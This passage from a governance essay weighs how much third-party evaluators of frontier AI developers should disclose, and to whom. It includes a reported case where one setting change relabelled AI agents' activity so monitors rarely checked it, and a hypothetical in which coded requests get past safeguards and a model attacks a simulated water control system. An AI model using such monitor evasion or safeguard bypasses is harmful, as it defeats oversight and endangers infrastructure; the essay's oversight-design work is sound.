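The only legal protection for evaluators in their table of American laws and bills comes from a federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would prevent people from suing licensed evaluators except for wilful misconduct. But these evaluators could still have to hand over their notes in a lawsuit against the developer.

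### Secrecy, publication and automatic transfer

The parties can still choose how much to reveal when no law or court order forces them to reveal more.

| Arrangement | What a frank developer risks | What the public learns | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | A leak or a court order | Nothing | Nothing, unless it asks or a law requires a report |
| Public summary | Bad publicity and further questions | The verdict, main limits and recommendations | The same, with some idea of what to ask for next |
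| Detailed public report with limited redactions | Critics, rivals and plaintiffs can read the findings | The findings and most of the evidence | The same, in enough detail to check the reasoning |
| Automatic transfer to the regulator | Any admission may start an investigation | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes it | The full opinion |

Keeping a review entirely secret gives the developer the least reason to withhold information from the evaluators, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer acted on the advice. Announcing only that a review took place barely helps them. Homewood and colleagues note that the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, keeps its reviews of power plants confidential but lets a plant say that it was reviewed. Charnock and colleagues warn that people may take such an announcement to mean that the developer's practices are adequate.

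A summary can mislead by what it leaves out. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness. The developer might press the evaluator to omit it because it caused no damage. A list of every serious finding, with a sentence on each, would make such omissions harder without requiring much technical detail.

A detailed report can be dangerous if it is published before the developer has fixed the flaws it describes. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it found that changing a single setting could relabel the activity of the company's AI agents so that the monitor was much less likely to check it. Publishing this before Anthropic fixed it could have shown someone else, or an AI agent, how to avoid the monitor. The evaluator can reduce the danger by withholding the technical steps until the developer has fixed the flaw, and setting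 a date after which it will at least disclose that the flaw exists.

Automatic transfer gives the regulator everything the evaluator receives, but the developer may disclose less to the evaluator as a result. Suppose a developer knows of ten serious flaws. It discloses eight to the evaluator under full secrecy, six if it expects a detailed public report, and three if everything goes to the regulator. The regulator then learns of three flaws through automatic transfer and up to six through the public report, so it can learn more by not insisting on a copy. If automatic transfer reduced disclosure only from eight flaws to seven, it would be the better choice for the regulator. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much AI developers would disclose under each arrangement.

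Developers can give the regulator and the public different documents. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers publish high-level summaries of the models they use internally and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This protects trade secrets and security information, but does little for a developer that mainly fears disclosure to the regulator.

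### The dispute over openness

Homewood and colleagues think confidential reviews can be "more open and collaborative" because managers and employees have less reason to resist them. They also warn that giving detailed findings to bodies close to regulators might lead companies to censor themselves. Both predictions are plausible, but Homewood and colleagues offer no direct evidence that AI developers disclose more in confidential reviews. They do not recommend complete secrecy. Even their least demanding option includes a public statement that the review took place, and their most demanding one combines a public summary with detailed private reports to customers, industry bodies and government.

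Charnock and colleagues accept that publication may discourage some developers from taking part, but they still want regular detailed reports, because without them outsiders cannot judge the findings or the developer's response. They also want developers to say publicly which recommendations they will follow, by when, and why they rejected any others.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different material. Interview notes and tentative concerns can stay confidential while the evaluator publishes its finished findings. An engineer can then speculate about why a test failed without that speculation appearing in a public report, and the public still learns that the test failed. But the company cannot use this arrangement to keep a serious finding secret, so it will still worry about its reputation.

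Critics of voluntary oversight also worry that a developer could cite a favourable opinion in its defence, telling a regulator or a court that independent experts had already approved its model. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluations can appear independent while running largely on developers' terms. They quote a survey in which an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show is described as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". In Connecticut, where an approved evaluation can give a company evidentiary support in a civil case, an evaluation limited in this way may still have legal value.

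A developer that can hide unfavourable opinions has an even better shield. Suppose an unsound safety case has a 30% chance of getting past any one evaluator. If the developer hires three in turn and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

A developer with opinions from several evaluators can show the regulator the one it prefers and keep the others secret. To prevent this, evaluators could record every review in a public register before it starts. A developer that relied on one opinion would also have to show the regulator that evaluator's whole file and any opinions from other evaluators on the same model. Similarly, a party that uses legal advice to defend itself in court generally cannot keep the rest of the advice on that subject secret.

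Even with full disclosure, a busy regulator may read the verdict and skip the evidence. The opinion should therefore carry no presumption that the model is safe or that the developer has obeyed the law. This makes the opinion less valuable to developers, and some may decide it is no longer worth having. Losing developers that mainly want protection seems acceptable, but the scheme may also lose some that wanted both protection and advice.

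Critics also worry that a regulator might wait months for the evaluator to finish while the developer releases the model or prepares its defence. The agreement can partly address this by setting a deadline and stating that the evaluation does not suspend any investigation. A regulator could still choose to wait, however. The American nuclear regulator partly did this when it cut its management inspections because the industry's own institute was doing similar work.

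### A serious flaw a week before release

Suppose that a week before the invented developer plans to release its model to the public, the neutral evaluator finds that requests written in a certain code get past all three safeguards. Using this code, a tester gets the model to break into a realistic copy of a water company's control system. The developer has no fix ready.

Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. They would add a government body for exceptional cases where the company has failed to act. They do not set detailed criteria or a timetable, so the parties would have to agree on both before the evaluation. One possible timetable for the final week follows.

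| When | Who hears about the flaw | What they receive | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The senior employee responsible for safety | The full finding, with steps to reproduce it | The names of any employees who helped the evaluator find it |
| Wednesday | The board's safety committee, if there is no adequate plan | The finding, the developer's plan and the evaluator's objections | The same names |
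| Thursday noon | The regulator, if the developer still plans to release the model with the flaw | A short warning and the developer's reply | Interview notes, trade secrets and unrelated weaknesses |
| After a fix, or within 90 days | The public | A description of the flaw and what the developer did | Details that would still help an attacker |

On Monday a second tester repeats the attack, because a mistaken warning could seriously harm the developer and make the next warning less credible. The senior employee has until Tuesday to correct factual errors. Some problems can be fixed quickly. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic fixed a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored in less than 24 hours.

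If the developer says it has fixed the flaw, the evaluator tests the new version, including with codes similar to the original, because a safeguard that blocks only one code has not solved the problem. The developer could also postpone the release or limit it to a small group of approved security researchers. If the evaluator agrees that the chosen measure removes the danger, it does not warn the regulator. The public later learns that the evaluator found a serious flaw and that the developer acted before releasing the model to everyone.

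The developer might instead dispute how serious the flaw is. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original review. With only a week available, the parties would have to choose the panel in advance and give it perhaps a day to answer. If the panel cannot decide by Thursday and the release is still going ahead, the evaluator should send the warning and explain the disagreement. The warning may prove unnecessary and cause trouble for the developer, but waiting could leave the water company exposed.

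The warning states which model version the evaluator tested, what the model did, how reliably the evaluator could reproduce that behavior and when the developer plans to release the model. The regulator does not automatically receive the rest of the file, though it may have powers to request more from the developer. No contract between the evaluator and the developer can limit those powers. The regulator would have to promise separately not to use the warning as evidence in a penalty case, and even that promise would not bind a private plaintiff.

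A warning may not stop the release. A Commission official has said that the EU will not apply its rules during testing, so the Commission might be unable to act until the model is on the market. SB 53 provides for fines but does not give California a general power to block a release. The warning would still let officials prepare, contact the developer and alert companies that run similar control systems. The developer would also find it much harder to claim later that it did not know about the danger.

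The parties have to define serious danger before the evaluation, when neither knows what the evaluator will find. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress, which would allow government action only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill refers to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An attack on one small town's water supply might fall below both figures. A lower threshold would protect more people, but it would also make developers worry about more of what they tell the evaluator.

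The agreement should let the evaluator warn the authorities at once if a danger is urgent, such as when the developer's staff are already using the model and it has begun attacking an outside system. The evaluator's staff should also keep any legal right to report serious wrongdoing, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, in case they think a warning is needed and their employer decides not to send one.

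### How the exception changes what the developer says at the start

Now suppose the developer already knew about the coded requests when the evaluation began. It has to decide whether to mention them, knowing that the evaluator may warn the regulator. With the earlier fine of 100 and the same chances of detection and a leak, silence costs the developer 20 on average.

If the developer tells the evaluator, it gets advice worth 10. A complete fix would make the flaw undetectable but delay the release, at a cost of D. The developer expects to lose 5 from a possible leak, so telling the evaluator and waiting for the fix is worth

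10 − 5 − D = 5 − D.

Alternatively, the developer could tell the evaluator, make a partial fix and release the model on time. The regulator could still find the remaining flaw, so the chance of a fine is 24%, as before. Without an exception for serious danger, this choice is worth 10 − 24, or −14. That is better than silence, so the developer always tells the evaluator. It waits for the complete fix if the delay costs less than 19, and otherwise releases the model with the partial fix.

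Under the exception, if the developer tells the evaluator and still releases the model on time, the evaluator warns the regulator. If a fine follows, that choice is worth −90. The developer therefore chooses between telling the evaluator and delaying release, worth 5 − D, where D is the cost of the delay, and saying nothing, worth −20. It tells the evaluator and waits if D is less than 25, and says nothing if D is more.

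The exception therefore helps when the delay costs between 19 and 25, because the developer now fixes the flaw before release instead of afterwards. It does harm when the delay costs more than 25, because the developer now hides a flaw it would previously have mentioned and partly fixed. The evaluator should look hardest for flaws that would take a long time to fix, since the developer has most reason to hide them.

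A promise not to fine the developer would not necessarily solve this. The regulator could respond to the warning by ordering the developer to postpone the release. The developer would then still bear the cost of the delay, and if that cost were above 25, it would do better to stay silent.

Starting the evaluation earlier would help more. A flaw that takes two months to fix would delay a release if the evaluator learned of it in the final week, but might cause no delay if the developer disclosed it three months earlier. The developer could then fix it and release the model on schedule, without the evaluator having to warn the regulator.
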